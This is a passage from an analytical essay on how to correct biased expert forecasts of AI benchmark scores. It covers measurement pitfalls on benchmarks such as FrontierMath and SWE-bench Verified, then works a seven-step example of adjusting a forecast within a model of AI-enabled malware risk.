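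The 2025 survey gave respondents OpenAI's own starting figure for FrontierMath, about 25% for o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 19%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later raised the year-end result from 66.3% to 72.6%. An analyst who used 66.3% would have calculated an average 2025 error of −0.19 instead of −0.27.

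The log-odds scale causes problems near its ends. It treats 100% as an achievable score, but Epoch AI reports estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If the real ceiling is 90%, the forecast of 88% was close to the maximum, and its error becomes +1.60 instead of +0.55. The average error for 2025 is then almost exactly zero, and the correction based on a break in 2022 disappears. Small differences also have large effects near the top of the scale. Three more points on FrontierMath (97% instead of 94%) would increase the size of the error there by 0.72, which is more than the whole-record correction.

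Small tests add noise to the measured errors. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), lower than Todd's figure of 53%. The benchmark's problems also change over time. According to a reader's comment under the institute's article, the 33% represents five problems solved out of 15. Solving a sixth would raise the log-odds by 0.29. If 33% replaced 53% as the result, the panel's error would be −1.11 instead of −1.94.

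Some errors never enter the record because the question is annulled. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores before September 2026. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems, so the record lost a forecast on the kind of test where recent errors have been largest.

### Correcting one expert's forecast in a risk model

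Suppose an analyst in December 2026 is building a model of the risk that criminals will use AI to write malware. An expert forecasts that the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark will be 40% at the end of 2027. In the model, the malware becomes feasible at a score of 80%.

1. **Fix the question and update the starting figure.** Write down the version of the benchmark, the date, the source of the score and the highest score the test allows. Then look up the current best score, because a best score on a fixed test can't fall. The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro needed no statistics to correct, since AI had passed it before 2026 began. Check the wording too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey with a different definition of AGI, they gave only 13% for 2070.

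2. **Separate the kinds of question.** For this forecast, use errors on benchmark scores about a year ahead, and leave the expert's estimates of harm alone. Even capabilities differ. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected game-playing and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language abilities to advance more slowly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a format that would help build separate records: in each of five categories, the forecaster names one task that AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

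3. **Find out what the expert has already corrected.** Todd, for example, says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed two mistakes that made his earlier forecasts too slow, and that his forecasts then became more accurate, so the later ones don't need correcting for those mistakes. If the expert can't say what they changed, the analyst should keep "no correction" among the possibilities.

4. **Pool by round.** Average the errors of comparable forecasters on each question, then average the questions in each round. If the expert has a record of their own, add part of the difference between their errors and their colleagues'. This expert has none, so the group's figures apply: −1.2, −0.29, −0.27 and −2.49.

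5. **Mix several assumptions about change.** Calculate the correction for each assumption and give each one a weight. With equal weight on every round, the correction is 1.07. With a one-year half-life, it is 1.65, and the drift model gives nearly the same (1.55). If the bias changed in 2025, only the latest round counts and the correction is 2.49.

6. **Widen the range.** The scatter between and within rounds has a combined standard deviation of about 1.2 in log-odds, and the range around the corrected forecast should be at least that wide. The experts' own ranges were too narrow. The median expert's 75th percentile for FrontierMath in 2030 was 93%, a score AI passed more than four years early.

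7. **Report the sensitivity.** Run the risk model under each assumption and show every result.

The table does this for the example. As in the earlier example about harm, the expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5% if AI reaches the dangerous level and 0.5% if it doesn't.

| Assumption | Correction | Corrected forecast | Chance of 80% or more | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 40% | 6% | 0.8% |
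| Every round counts equally | +1.07 | 66% | 27% | 1.7% |
| One-year half-life | +1.65 | 78% | 45% | 2.5% |
| Only the latest round counts | +2.49 | 89% | 73% | 3.8% |
| Equal mix of the four | +1.30 | 71% | 38% | 2.2% |

In the mix, the 80% range for the score runs from about 27% to 94%. It is wide because it includes both the uncertainty about next year's models and the disagreement among the four assumptions. A narrower range would require more confidence in one of those assumptions than four rounds can support.

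The choice of weights is a judgement, but there is one relevant precedent. Forecasters adjusted after the large errors of 2021, and a full correction the following year would have made most of their forecasts worse. An analyst who expects the same after 2026 might give "no correction" half the weight and divide the rest equally. Those weights would lower the chance of reaching 80% from 38% to 27%, and the overall risk from 2.2% to 1.7%.
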